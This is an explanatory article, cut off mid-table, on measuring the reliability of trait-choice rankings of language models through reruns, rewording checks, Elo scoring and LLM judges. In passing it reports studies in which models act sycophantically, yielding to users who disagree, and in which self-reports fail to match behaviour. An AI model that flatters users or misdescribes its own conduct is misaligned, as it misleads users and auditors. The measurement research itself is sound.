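# How reliable are trait-choice rankings of language models? Reruns, rewordings, topics and conversational contexts

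## The test and the ways its result can vary

Character training is the part of a language model's development that shapes the assistant's personality, including how warm or blunt it is, how readily it agrees, and what it appears to value. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, and neither has published a full account of how. The trait-choice test measures the outcome. A tester gives the model two adjectives and tells it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A second model, the judge, then reads the reply and names the trait. Thousands of these choices are combined into a trait ranking, which orders all the tested adjectives by how often the model chose them over the others.

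Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Open Character Training*, alongside the first openly published method of character training. Their ranking gives every trait a precise-looking number. Readers can't tell from that number alone how much it would change if someone reran the test, reworded the instruction slightly, or took the users' messages from cookery instead of tax.

### One trial from start to finish

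A trial begins with a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The prompt is a fixed template with three gaps. It tells the model that it is an AI system about to converse with a person, and that it must respond throughout in the manner of one of two traits, which fill the first two gaps as Choice 1 and Choice 2. The last gap holds the condition for choosing. In the main version, the model picks the trait it "would most like to adopt". One variant asks for the trait that feels most like the model, and another asks for a random pick. The model need not state or justify its choice, since doing so would be "jarring and confusing to your conversational partner".

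The test draws the two traits at random from a list of 144 single words. The list mixes tone (*warm*, *sarcastic*, *gentle*) with habits of thought (*empirical*, *intuitive*), form (*concise*, *metaphorical*) and something closer to moral character (*ethical*, *arrogant*, *sycophantic*). Maiya and colleagues present it as a broad sample of interaction styles and don't claim it is complete. It contains near-synonyms, such as *systematic*, *methodical* and *structured*, and some words that are hard to act out. It isn't obvious what a *universal* or an *organic* answer to a programming question would look like, or how a judge would recognize one.

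The user's message comes next, drawn at random from WildChat, a public collection of messages that real people sent to a chatbot. In an invented example, the traits are *poetic* (Choice 1) and *methodical* (Choice 2), and the user asks whether to report the money from selling some old camera lenses on a tax return. The model replies with four numbered steps: find out what each lens cost, compare that with the sale price, look up the threshold for the year, and keep the receipts. The judge, a model called GLM 4.5 Air, classifies the reply as *methodical*, which counts as a win for *methodical* and a loss for *poetic*.

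The model's choice of trait is never observed directly and has to be inferred from its reply. A win for *methodical* could mean that the model chose that trait, that it chose *poetic* but found little to be poetic about, or that it ignored the instruction and answered as it answers every tax question, leaving the judge to pick the nearer label. A single win therefore shows only that one judge found one reply closer to one word than to another. It takes many trials with many different messages before the wins begin to reflect the model rather than the topic of tax.

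### From wins to scores

Trials become a ranking through Elo scores, a system from competitive chess. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, describes the procedure as a tournament of thousands of head-to-head matches in which the chosen trait is the winner. (He is a co-author of the Maiya paper.) Before each match the current scores imply a probability that trait A beats trait B:

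P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

After the match, each trait's score moves in proportion to the surprise:

new score = old score + K × (result − P)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change in ratings. If *methodical* is rated 1100 and *poetic* 1000, the formula gives *methodical* a 64% chance of winning. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. With K at 32, *methodical* gains about 11.5 points if the judge picks it and loses about 20.5 if the judge picks *poetic*. The rating of *poetic* changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

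The scores are relative, because any points one trait gains are lost by another. A trait's score can rise because the model has come to favour it more or because the model has come to favour the other traits less. A middling score for *ethical* would show only that the model picks *ethical* over the other words on the list about half the time, not that the model is moderately ethical.

Elo was designed for chess, where players improve and decline, so its updating rule gives recent games more weight. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change in this way. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) observed in *Elo Uncovered* that researchers had adopted Elo to compare language models but had hardly examined whether it suits competitors of constant strength. In a trait ranking, because later verdicts count for more, processing the same 25,000 verdicts in a different order slightly changes the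 final scores.

### Why not just ask the model?

Maiya and colleagues decided against using a questionnaire, which would take far fewer resources, because earlier work had found only a weak link between what models report about themselves and how people perceive them or how they act. One of the studies they cite, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), gave personality questionnaires to 12 instruction-tuned models and then tested the same models on tasks adapted from psychology. These included a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model abandons its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagrees. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from human studies, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

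Another of their results is more directly relevant to character training. When Han and colleagues prompted models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but sycophancy in the dilemma task barely changed (0.03, p = 0.67). Someone who checked the intervention only by questionnaire would have concluded that it worked.

Later studies mostly agree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' agreement with statements about themselves to their behaviour in scenarios built from those statements. The self-reports often did not predict which models would show more of a trait. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that this is because models' answers about themselves seem to reflect how AI systems behave in general, and very little of how the particular model behaves. Other models' answers about themselves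 predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24).

There is some evidence that self-reports can match behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers to a fine-grained questionnaire matched their behaviour in the same session about as well as people's stated intentions match what they do. When the questionnaire and the behaviour were in different sessions, the link held for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy, a trait that anyone checking an assistant would particularly want to know about.

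An auditor, in the broad sense, may be a developer's own researcher or an outsider. The auditor wants a trait ranking to provide evidence that character training produced the intended traits, and preferably a warning if it produced others. Maiya and colleagues train each persona from a constitution, a list of around ten first-person statements about how the assistant behaves. Their *loving* constitution describes an assistant that is kind, patient and encouraging. An auditor would rank the 144 traits before and after training, check that *gentle* and *loving* had risen, and then look for changes the constitution didn't call for, such as a rise in *sycophantic*. Maiya and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to adjust the wording of a constitution. A 2026 forum post, *a list of research directions in character training*, treats their evaluations as a good starting point and proposes others,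 including a check of how closely a trained model's profile of values matches its constitution.

An audit of this kind subtracts one ranking from another, so the random error in both ends up in the difference.

The trait-choice test is artificial in its own way, even though it no longer asks the model to describe itself. Users almost never give a model two adjectives and ask it to choose one. The test alone doesn't show whether a model that picks *patient* on request is also patient when nobody has mentioned patience.

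### The same test on commercial models

Maiya and colleagues worked with three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They sampled 25,000 responses and verdicts to compute the scores, and repeated the experiment with the other two conditions. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) then applied the method to large developers' models. They tested nine models of early 2026: GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B and Trinity Mini. They added the older GPT-4o to see what had changed between OpenAI's generations. To save money, they mostly chose the smaller models in each family. Each model went through 10,256 single-turn trials with the same 144 traits, for 102,560 responses in all.

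The 144 traits form 10,296 pairs, so these totals allow few trials per pair. Maiya and colleagues' 25,000 trials average about 2.4 per pair and about 350 per trait. Krishna and colleagues' 10,256 trials average just under one per pair and about 140 per trait. If each pair is drawn independently, about 9% of pairs never meet in the larger design and about 37% never meet in the smaller one. Elo can still rank two traits that never met, using their results against common opponents, but the result for any single pair rests on very few replies, or none.

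The later study's paper leaves out some details that matter for repeating it. Krishna and colleagues say that they borrowed the method "with small modifications", but they don't specify the condition in the template or where the users' messages came from, though they have released their code and data. Their judge is also GLM 4.5 Air, which they call a base model, one without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But Maiya and colleagues used a model of that name to follow detailed instructions, and Lambert praises it for that ability. The two studies may therefore have used different versions of the judge under the same name.

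### Where a second run can differ

Almost every step of a trial can come out differently the next time. The table groups these sources of variation under three questions: whether the same test gives the same result again (*rerun*), whether a test with different words but the same meaning gives the same result (*rewording*), and whether the ranking holds when the surroundings of the choice change (*context*).

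| What can differ | How it enters | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The model's sampling | The model picks words partly at random, so one prompt yields many replies | Rerun |
| The judge's verdict | The judge samples too, and borderline replies can go either way | Rerun |
| The pairs drawn | A trait may meet stronger or weaker opponents | Rerun |
| The order of the two traits | A model may lean towards whatever stands as Choice 1 | Rerun if drawn afresh each time; rewording if the tester swaps it on purpose |
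| The user's message | Some messages suit one trait better than the other | Rerun if drawn from the same collection; context if the tester changes the topic |
| The Elo calculation | The order of the updates shifts the scores slightly | Rerun |
| The template | Another phrasing may favour other traits | Rewording |
| The context | The topic, the user, the task and the conversation so far all surround the choice | Context |
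| The model version | The developer may have changed the model | None of them: it is another model |

Disagreement means something different in each case, which is why the questions are separate. When two identical runs disagree, there is too much random variation, which more trials will reduce. When two phrasings disagree by more than identical runs do, more trials won't help, because the ranking partly reflects the wording. When two contexts disagree, there may be nothing wrong with the test, because a model with a stable character may be methodical about tax and playful about birthday verses.

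*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a character trait as a consistent pattern in a model's behaviour over a stated set of inputs, so a trait always belongs to a model together with the situations in which it was observed. In one experiment, several models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to LGBTQ people, and the sampling was repeated 100 times. Each model's score varied across the repeats, less for GPT-4 than for GPT-3, and a single run would not have shown how much.

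In the table, the user's message and the order of the traits can each fall into two categories, which can cause confusion when people compare studies. If each trial draws a new message from the same pool, the differences between messages are noise and tend to average out. Replacing that pool with medical questions changes the context. Similarly, a lean towards Choice 1 adds noise to the scores if it affects both traits of a pair equally often, but under a fixed order it raises the scores of the same traits in every run.

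Judges have order effects too. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports diagnostics for a judge that chose between two answers, a task related to naming a trait. Swapping the labels A and B changed the judge's preferences little, with a correlation of 0.89 to 0.90 between the two labellings. Swapping which answer came first changed them more, with a correlation of 0.65 to 0.72. Averaging over both orders removed the general lean towards the first answer but not the disagreements specific to each comparison. Maiya and colleagues ran their judge at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its sampling nearly deterministic. This makes its choice on a given prompt more consistent but does not reduce a lean that depends on how the options are arranged in the prompt.

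The model version is the easiest item to overlook. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026), laboratories make small personality changes over time to improve the user's experience, and these often don't show up in public evaluations. A rerun three months later may therefore test a different version, even through the same service and under the same model name. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists unannounced updates by providers among the common reasons studies can't be replicated. Lin recommends recording the provider, the version, the date of each query, the sampling settings, the exact prompts and the raw outputs. Providers can't change weights that researchers have already downloaded, which is one advantage of the small models in the Maiya study.

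### Reliability and validity

Lin distinguishes reliability from validity, two properties that people easily confuse. Reliability is the stability of a measurement. It includes agreement between repeated administrations of the test (the rerun question) and between prompts with equivalent meaning (the rewording question). Validity is whether the scores reflect what they are meant to measure, here the model's character. Establishing it requires several kinds of evidence, such as the content of the test, how the model produces its responses, and how the scores relate to things outside the test.

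A test can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. If a model always adopts Choice 1 and the tester's program lists each pair in alphabetical order, *abstract* wins all its matches, *academic* wins all except those against *abstract*, and *wise* loses every time. A second run produces an identical ranking, but that ranking reflects only alphabetical order. If the program shuffled each pair instead, every trait would stay near its starting score, and two runs would produce unrelated rankings. That low reliability would be more informative than the perfect reliability of the alphabetical test.

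In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours specific to language models, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. Scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing on the same qualities, and the average correlation between self-report and human rating was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average in guardedness. More reruns would not have exposed this gap, because the self-descriptions were already very stable.

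In the trait-choice test, an error of this kind is most likely to come from the judge. Contreras also had three language models rate the same writing. Their ratings agreed moderately with the human ones (an average correlation of 0.51), but their verbosity ratings followed length much more closely, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.44 for people. A judge that rates this way might give *verbose* and *elaborate* a win for every long reply, and would do so again in every rerun.

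In the Maiya study, GLM 4.5 Air was also the teacher as well as the judge. It wrote the example replies from which the small models learned their personas, and later classified which traits the trained models were showing. If it applies the word *gentle* differently from a person, training may pass that usage on to the small models, and the judge will then label the result gentle. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using a model as the judge may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend human raters and a second judge. Krishna and colleagues avoid this particular circularity because they trained no models, and they left GLM's own assistant models out of their sample because they were concerned that the judge would favour them. But all ten of their rankings still depend on how one judge interprets 144 words.

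## Rerunning the same test and measuring agreement

A rerun repeats the whole trait-choice test with nothing changed on purpose, and the tester then compares the two trait rankings.

The procedure is short:

1. Fix everything the tester controls: the versions of the tested model and the judge, the template and its condition, the list of traits, the pool of users' messages, the sampling settings, the number of trials and the scoring method. Lin's workflow also asks researchers to settle the stopping rule in advance, which keeps anyone from adding trials until the ranking looks right.
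2. Run the full number of trials with a new random seed. The program draws new pairs, orders and messages, and both models generate their text afresh.
3. Compute a separate ranking from each run.
4. Compare the rankings, and report how many runs went into the comparison.

The runs should be close together in time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, points out that evidence of reliability for one model version doesn't carry over to the next. If trials alternate between the two runs, an unannounced update affects both equally.

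### What to draw again

A tester can also repeat only part of the test, and each partial rerun isolates a different source of variation.

| Rerun | Stays the same | Changes | What disagreement measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | Pairs, messages, replies | Verdicts | The judge's inconsistency |
| Same prompts | Pairs, order of the traits, messages | Replies, verdicts | Sampling by the model and the judge |
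| Fresh draws | Settings only | Pairs, order, messages, replies, verdicts | All the random variation in a ranking |

The published agreement figure should come from reruns with freshly drawn prompts, because reusing the same prompts also repeats any chance effects of the first draw. If *poetic* happened to be paired mostly with tax and programming questions in the first run, it is paired with the same questions in the second and scores low both times, so the two rankings agree on a result that came from chance.

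The partial reruns help diagnose why agreement is poor. If agreement is poor on fresh draws but good on the same prompts, the tester needs more messages and more pairs, and would waste money by sampling each prompt again.

### Agreement on a single choice

Let p be the probability that one exact prompt ends in a win for a given trait. Two independent runs of that prompt give the same winner with probability

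repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a model picks one of two traits with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.7 this is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, not much better than the 0.50 of a coin toss. At p = 0.9 it is 0.82. For two runs to agree 95% of the time, p has to be about 0.97.

A ranking can be stable even when single choices often change on a rerun. Suppose *methodical* wins each of its matches with probability 0.7 and plays about 142 of them, the average per trait in the smaller of the two published designs. Its share of wins will fall between roughly 62% and 78% in 95% of runs, so it will finish well above the middle almost every time, even though 42% of its single results change on a rerun.

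Repeat agreement also shows how much noise a same-prompts rerun misses. If two traits each win half of their meetings over the whole pool of messages, the variance of one result is 0.25. Sampling accounts for (1 − repeat agreement) / 2 of that variance, and differences between prompts account for the rest. With a repeat agreement of 0.58, sampling contributes 0.21, or 84% of the variance, so a same-prompts rerun captures most of the noise. With a repeat agreement of 0.90, sampling contributes 0.05, or 20%. The other 80% comes from which messages the program drew, and a same-prompts rerun misses it.

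Temperature controls how much chance enters when a model picks its next word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, so rerunning the same prompts gives almost perfect agreement, even if the ranking depends heavily on which prompts were drawn. Temperature 0 also tends to hide the difference between slight and strong preferences. At ordinary settings, a model might choose *warm* over *formal* 55% of the time on one prompt and 99% of the time on another, but at temperature 0 it would tend to choose *warm* every time on both. Lin's review makes the general point that the most reliable settings may be the least representative of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

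A sensible compromise is to run the tested model at the settings its users get and the judge at or near temperature 0, because the judge is used to measure the tested model.

### Agreement between two rankings

The usual summary is the Spearman correlation. With n traits, no ties, and d the difference between a trait's ranks in the two runs,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Kendall's tau counts pairs of traits instead of distances. If C pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and D pairs stand in opposite orders,

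τ = (C − D) / (n × (n − 1) / 2)

Tau is easier to interpret because a value of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs keep their order. It is usually lower than Spearman for the same two rankings, so a tau from one study isn't directly comparable with a Spearman from another.

Top-k overlap is the number of traits that appear in the top k of both rankings, divided by k. It suits an auditor who cares mainly about which traits rank highest. Two unrelated rankings of 144 traits would share about 14% of their top 20 by chance.

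All of these can look excellent while one trait moves a very long way. When Krishna and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, *poetic* fell from 29th place to 124th, the largest drop in their data. Imagine that this had been the only real change, so that the 95 traits it passed each moved up one place. The sum of d² would be 95² + 95 = 9,120, and with 144 traits

ρ = 1 − 6 × 9,120 / 2,985,840 ≈ 0.98

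Tau would also be 0.98, and the top 20 wouldn't change. Someone who looked only at the coefficients would conclude that the two models had the same character, though one had largely stopped choosing to be poetic.

In fact the Spearman correlation between those two models was 0.831, because many other traits moved too. *Patient* rose 62 places, *conservative* rose 61 and *idealistic* fell 62. Working backwards from 0.831 gives a root-mean-square shift of about 24 places per trait. A report of a rerun should therefore list the largest movements of single traits next to the coefficient. (How far a trait must move before noise becomes an unlikely explanation is the question of the smallest detectable change, which a later section takes up.)

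### The reliability of one run and of several

Spearman and tau compare two rankings at a time. The intraclass correlation works with the scores from any number of runs, and gives the share of their variance that comes from lasting differences between traits:

ICC for one run = V(traits) / (V(traits) + V(noise))

ICC for the average of k runs = V(traits) / (V(traits) + V(noise) / k)

To estimate the ICC for one run and for the average of k runs, let W be the variance of a trait's scores across the runs, averaged over all traits, and let B be k times the variance of the traits' average scores. Then the ICC is (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W) for one run and (B − W) / B for the average. Some versions of the ICC also count it as error when every score in one run is higher than in another. Elo scores have a fixed average, so this can't happen and the choice of version matters little here. The ICC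 can also describe agreement across changed situations, but it means something different there.

The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of one run, R, into the reliability of an average over k runs:

R(k) = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

If a single run has a reliability of 0.67, five runs give 3.35 / 3.68 = 0.91. Reaching 0.95 would take ten runs, twice as many for a gain of about 0.04.

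Noise also lowers the correlation between two different rankings, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R of ranking A × R of ranking B)

If a tester ranks the traits with two templates, one run each, and each ranking has a reliability of 0.67, the two rankings will correlate at only about 0.67 even if the wording makes no difference. Without a rerun, the tester would attribute the disagreement to the wording. Lin's review explains that low reliability limits what any validity study can find, since a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can't correlate above about 0.63 with any other measure, however accurate the other one is. Established questionnaires for people usually have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90, and the widely used Big Five Inventory-2 reaches 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks.

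The last two formulas hold for scores and only approximately for ranks. With 144 traits the approximation is usually good enough for planning.

### What a trial budget buys

The precision of a score depends on how many comparisons each trait gets: about 142 in Krishna and colleagues' design and 347 in that of Maiya and colleagues. The formula follows from the Elo curve. A trait that wins a share p of its matches stands 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points above its opponents. The share itself has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n) after n comparisons. Multiplying that by the slope of the curve gives

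standard error in Elo points ≈ 174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

For a trait in the middle of the ranking, p is 0.5 and the formula reduces to 347 / √n. This gives 29 points with 142 comparisons and 19 points with 347 comparisons.

A standard error of 29 points matters more when the model's true scores are closer together. The table uses the standard error to estimate the reliability of one run for two illustrative cases, in which the true scores have a standard deviation of 50 or 100 points.

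| Trials in the run | Comparisons per trait | Standard error | Reliability, spread of 50 | Reliability, spread of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 35 | 59 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 10,256 | 142 | 29 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 25,000 | 347 | 19 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 50,000 | 694 | 13 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 1,389 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The same number of trials therefore gives a more reliable ranking for a model with strong preferences than for one with weak preferences. Maiya and colleagues found that the average Spearman correlation between their three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before character training to 0.87 after training on the *loving* constitution, and they concluded that training made the models converge. Training also spread the scores much more widely, which increases reliability and would raise the correlation even without convergence. But for noise to explain the whole rise, reliability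 before training would have to be about 0.5, which means that the untrained models' true scores varied no more than the 19-point error. That seems unlikely, so most of the convergence is probably real.

Krishna and colleagues' main finding needs more caution. They report that models agree most about the traits at the top and bottom and least about those ranked 51st to 100th, and they argue that this middle band is where each model's personality lies. Noise would produce the same pattern. Scores crowd together in the middle of a bell-shaped distribution, so a small error there moves a trait past many neighbours. If the scores follow such a curve with a spread of 100 to 150 points, an error of 29 points shifts a middle trait by 11 to 16 places. The models' ranks for a middle trait had an average standard deviation of 22.5 places, so noise could account for roughly a quarter to a half of the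 variance. The ranks of some traits, such as *poetic* at 36.8, vary more than this explanation allows. Rerunning the test on a single model would show how much of the pattern appears without any differences between models.

#### What the calculation assumes

The standard errors above rest on three assumptions, and each one makes them look smaller than they may be.

Lopsided matches carry less information than even ones, so a trait that wins 90% of its matches has a standard error of about 49 points with 142 comparisons. Traits near the top and bottom are often further apart, so their ranks may still be fairly secure.

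The standard error of 29 points assumes that trials are independent. If the program keeps reusing a few messages, a trait's results on the same message tend to go the same way. If the trait's 142 comparisons use only ten different messages, and results on the same message correlate at 0.16, the standard error rises to about 51 points. In a workflow for researchers, Lin warns against counting dependent outputs as separate observations and asks them to report how many clusters the data contain.

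The scores are fitted together, as the set of values that makes all the recorded results most likely. The usual model is Bradley-Terry, which gives each trait a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). This is the Elo curve in another form, with the Elo score equal to 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. The order of the results does not affect the fit.

Sequential Elo adds noise from the order of the updates, and with a large K this noise is considerable. At K = 32, a score mostly reflects a trait's last few dozen matches and keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of a little over 50 points, however many trials are run. A smaller K reduces the fluctuation but makes the scores adjust more slowly. At K = 8, a moderately strong or weak trait has moved only about four fifths of the way from its starting score to its eventual level after 142 matches. A tester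 can avoid the problem without running more trials by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts already collected.

### A full protocol from a study of film preferences

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, ran most of these checks on choices between films rather than traits. They asked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral which of two films they preferred, and each model answered with a single letter, A or B. The set of 200 films included some admired by critics, some commercially successful and some both. Each model made 4,000 comparisons in each of five independent runs, and they fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each run. They set their pass marks before the analysis.

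To check how consistent single choices were, they presented the same pair of films ten times. Consistency is the share of answers that match the majority, and a model needed a mean of at least 0.95 to pass. All eight models passed, with values from 0.959 to 1.000. Most of the inconsistent answers came from pairs of films with nearly equal strengths.

For the complete rerun, Jee and Shaw correlated every pair of each model's five rankings and required a mean Spearman correlation above 0.80. The means ranged from 0.831 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.925 for GPT-5.4 Nano. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five such runs, which they use in their main analysis, has a reliability of roughly 0.96 to 0.98.

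Claude Haiku 4.5 had the least stable ranking of the eight models, yet it was one of three that gave identical answers in all 400 repeated calls. Jee and Shaw ran every model at temperature 0, so almost nothing could vary when they repeated a pair. Repeating only single choices would therefore have made Haiku look perfectly reliable, but each complete run used new pairs and new presentation orders, which was enough to lower the correlation between runs to 0.83.

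The rewording check used four questions with the four larger models, again with 4,000 comparisons for each wording. Three questions asked which film the model preferred, which it liked more, and which was closer to its taste. Their rankings agreed at a mean Spearman correlation of 0.843 to 0.884, depending on the model. This is within the range for plain reruns, so most of the disagreement between these wordings looks like ordinary noise. The fourth question asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, and its rankings correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31, or perhaps 0.35 after correcting for attenuation. Jee and Shaw had expected the gap, since recommending a film to strangers is a different task from preferring it.

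Jee and Shaw's last check looked for circular preferences, where a model picks film A over B, B over C, and C over A, so no single ranking can fit its choices. If a model answered at random, 25% of sets of three films would be circular. In simulations where choices followed the fitted strengths, 16.1% to 19.9% were circular by chance. The real models produced 3.8% to 12.7%. Their choices were thus more consistent than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, probably in part because temperature 0 removes the randomness it assumes. The fitted strengths also correctly predicted 69% to 83% of the comparisons that Jee and Shaw had left out of the fit.

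The same protocol can be used for the trait-choice test, but the film study's numbers may not carry over. The trait-choice test has a judge, a user's message and a free-form reply, each of which adds variation that the film study didn't have. On the other hand, each film had only about 40 comparisons per run on average, against 142 or 347 for a trait. The program also chose later pairs based on earlier results, concentrating on closely matched films and the upper part of the ranking. Chance results early in a run could in principle have affected the rest of it, although Jee and Shaw argue that the five runs would then have disagreed more than they did.

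### How often judges contradict themselves

In nearly all the research on judges, the judge picks the better of two replies rather than naming a trait. The results still give some idea of what to expect from trait naming.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of closely matched replies, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. Most of these verdicts came from a minority of the pairs. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on ten pairs, while on eight others more than 20% of its verdicts went against the majority. A trait judge might well show the same division, choosing consistently between *arrogant* and *gentle* but almost at random between *systematic* and *methodical*.

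Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. That is slightly too optimistic, because either of the two runs can differ from the judge's usual verdict. The repeat-agreement formula gives a figure between 14% and 24%, depending on how the inconsistency is distributed across the pairs. Yagubyan also describes shuffling the order of the replies from trial to trial but treats reply A as the one that came first, so it is unclear whether the order varied. If it did, the changed verdicts reflect the judge's reactions to order as well as its sampling.

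Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining flips come from small numerical differences that the provider's servers introduce between calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) also found that single verdicts flipped between reruns at temperature 0, for two judges from different model families with their versions fixed. The same candidate model still won overall in all ten reruns, whichever label it carried. One candidate was clearly stronger, though, and the overall winner might have changed between reruns if the two had been closer.

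In Yagubyan's data, it took an average of 11 repeated verdicts for the majority to match the 50-trial majority with 95% probability. Judging the same reply again is rarely the best use of the money for a trait ranking, because it averages out only the judge's noise, while a new trial averages out noise from every source. Judging a few hundred replies twice is enough to find out how much of the noise comes from the judge.

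#### Reversals when the order changes

Judges reverse their choices far more often when the options swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of them, a small Qwen model on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons across a panel of judges.

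*Who Judges Matters* shows that a disagreement rate above 50% can't come from random wavering alone. Suppose a judge has a real preference between two replies and follows it with probability p. Its two verdicts will then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A higher rate requires a judge whose choices depend on the order of the replies. One member of the panel, a Gemma model, picked whichever reply came first in about 88% of its choices. A rate below 50% is ambiguous, because either noise or a mild lean towards one position could produce it.

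Reversed verdicts also carry little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on a benchmark with reference verdicts. The original verdict matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same after a swap, but on 47–51% of the pairs whose verdict reversed, about what guessing would achieve.

In the trait-choice test, the equivalent swap changes which trait name comes first in the judge's prompt. Shuffling the names stops the judge's position bias from favouring particular traits, but the bias still lowers reliability. If the judge chooses by position on 30% of trials, a trait that truly beats an average opponent 90% of the time will be recorded as winning only 78% of the time, and its lead will shrink from 382 points to 220. The traits keep their expected order, but their scores lie closer together while the noise stays about as large. The shuffle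 should also be independent of the one in the tested model's prompt. Otherwise, a model's bias towards Choice 1 and a judge's bias towards the first name will reinforce each other.

A tester can instead ask for each verdict in both orders and keep only those that agree. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, collect simulated users' preferences this way. Maiya and colleagues did the same when their judge compared the coherence of two replies, but they describe no such step for the trait verdicts. Filtering removes close calls, which makes a model look more decisive than it is, and *Who Judges Matters* cautions that it changes which comparisons and which judges remain in the data. Counting a verdict that flips with the order as half a win for each side avoids this selection, and Shen and colleagues do this in their supplementary scores.

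### No published rerun coefficient

Neither of the two studies that used the 144 traits reports a rerun coefficient. Maiya and colleagues repeated their experiment to check stability, but they changed the condition for choosing each time, so differences between repeats could come from the rewording or from noise. Their code repository may contain an unreported rerun with the same wording, though nothing in the paper suggests it does. Krishna and colleagues say they released all the data they generated, which contains one run for each of their ten models.

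The correlations between different models give a rough lower limit on reliability. By the attenuation formula, two rankings can't correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 correlated at 0.906, the highest value among the nine current models, so neither ranking can have a reliability much below 0.906² ≈ 0.82. The same reasoning, applied to GPT-4o's correlation with GPT-5.1, gives GPT-4o a lower limit of 0.69. These limits hold only if the errors in the two rankings are independent. If every model answered the same randomly drawn list of pairs and messages, the list would have introduced some of the same errors into every ranking, and the true reliabilities could be lower. The trial count is 40 short of the 10,296 possible pairs, which would fit a shared list that used each pair once, but the paper doesn't confirm that the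 models shared a list.

An analyst could get a better estimate from the released responses, without collecting new replies from the tested models. For any one model, the analyst can randomly split the 10,256 trials into two halves, fit a Bradley-Terry ranking to each, and correlate the two rankings. Each half has about 71 comparisons per trait. If the halves correlated at 0.80, the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 would give a reliability of about 0.89 for the full run. Repeating the split a few hundred times and averaging the results would keep the estimate from depending on any one split.

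## Rewording the question

A rewording check repeats the test with an instruction that has the same meaning but different wording. Psychologists call agreement between such versions parallel-forms reliability. Lin describes it as a test of whether an instrument measures the intended quality or only the effect of its own wording.

The trait-choice test is more exposed to this problem than a questionnaire. Each questionnaire item has its own sentence, so the oddities of single sentences partly cancel when the tester averages over items. When Contreras split each scale of his questionnaire into odd- and even-numbered items, the two halves agreed at 0.927 to 0.995 (corrected for their shorter length), although they shared no sentences. The trait-choice test uses the same template in every trial, so if the phrasing happens to favour *gentle*, it does so in all 25,000 trials.

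### Writing versions that ask the same thing

The most important part of the template is the condition for choosing. The table sorts some possible replacements for the condition "whichever trait you would most like to adopt".

| Replacement | Use it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "you would most like to take on" | Yes | Same wish, same act |
| "you would prefer to adopt" | Yes | With two options, the preferred one is the one the model would most like |
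| "you would most enjoy" | Doubtful | A model could want a trait for reasons other than enjoyment |
| "you think is best" | No | Asks for a judgement of merit |
| "would help this person most" | No | Asks about the user's needs |
| "you would least like to adopt" | No | Reverses the question |

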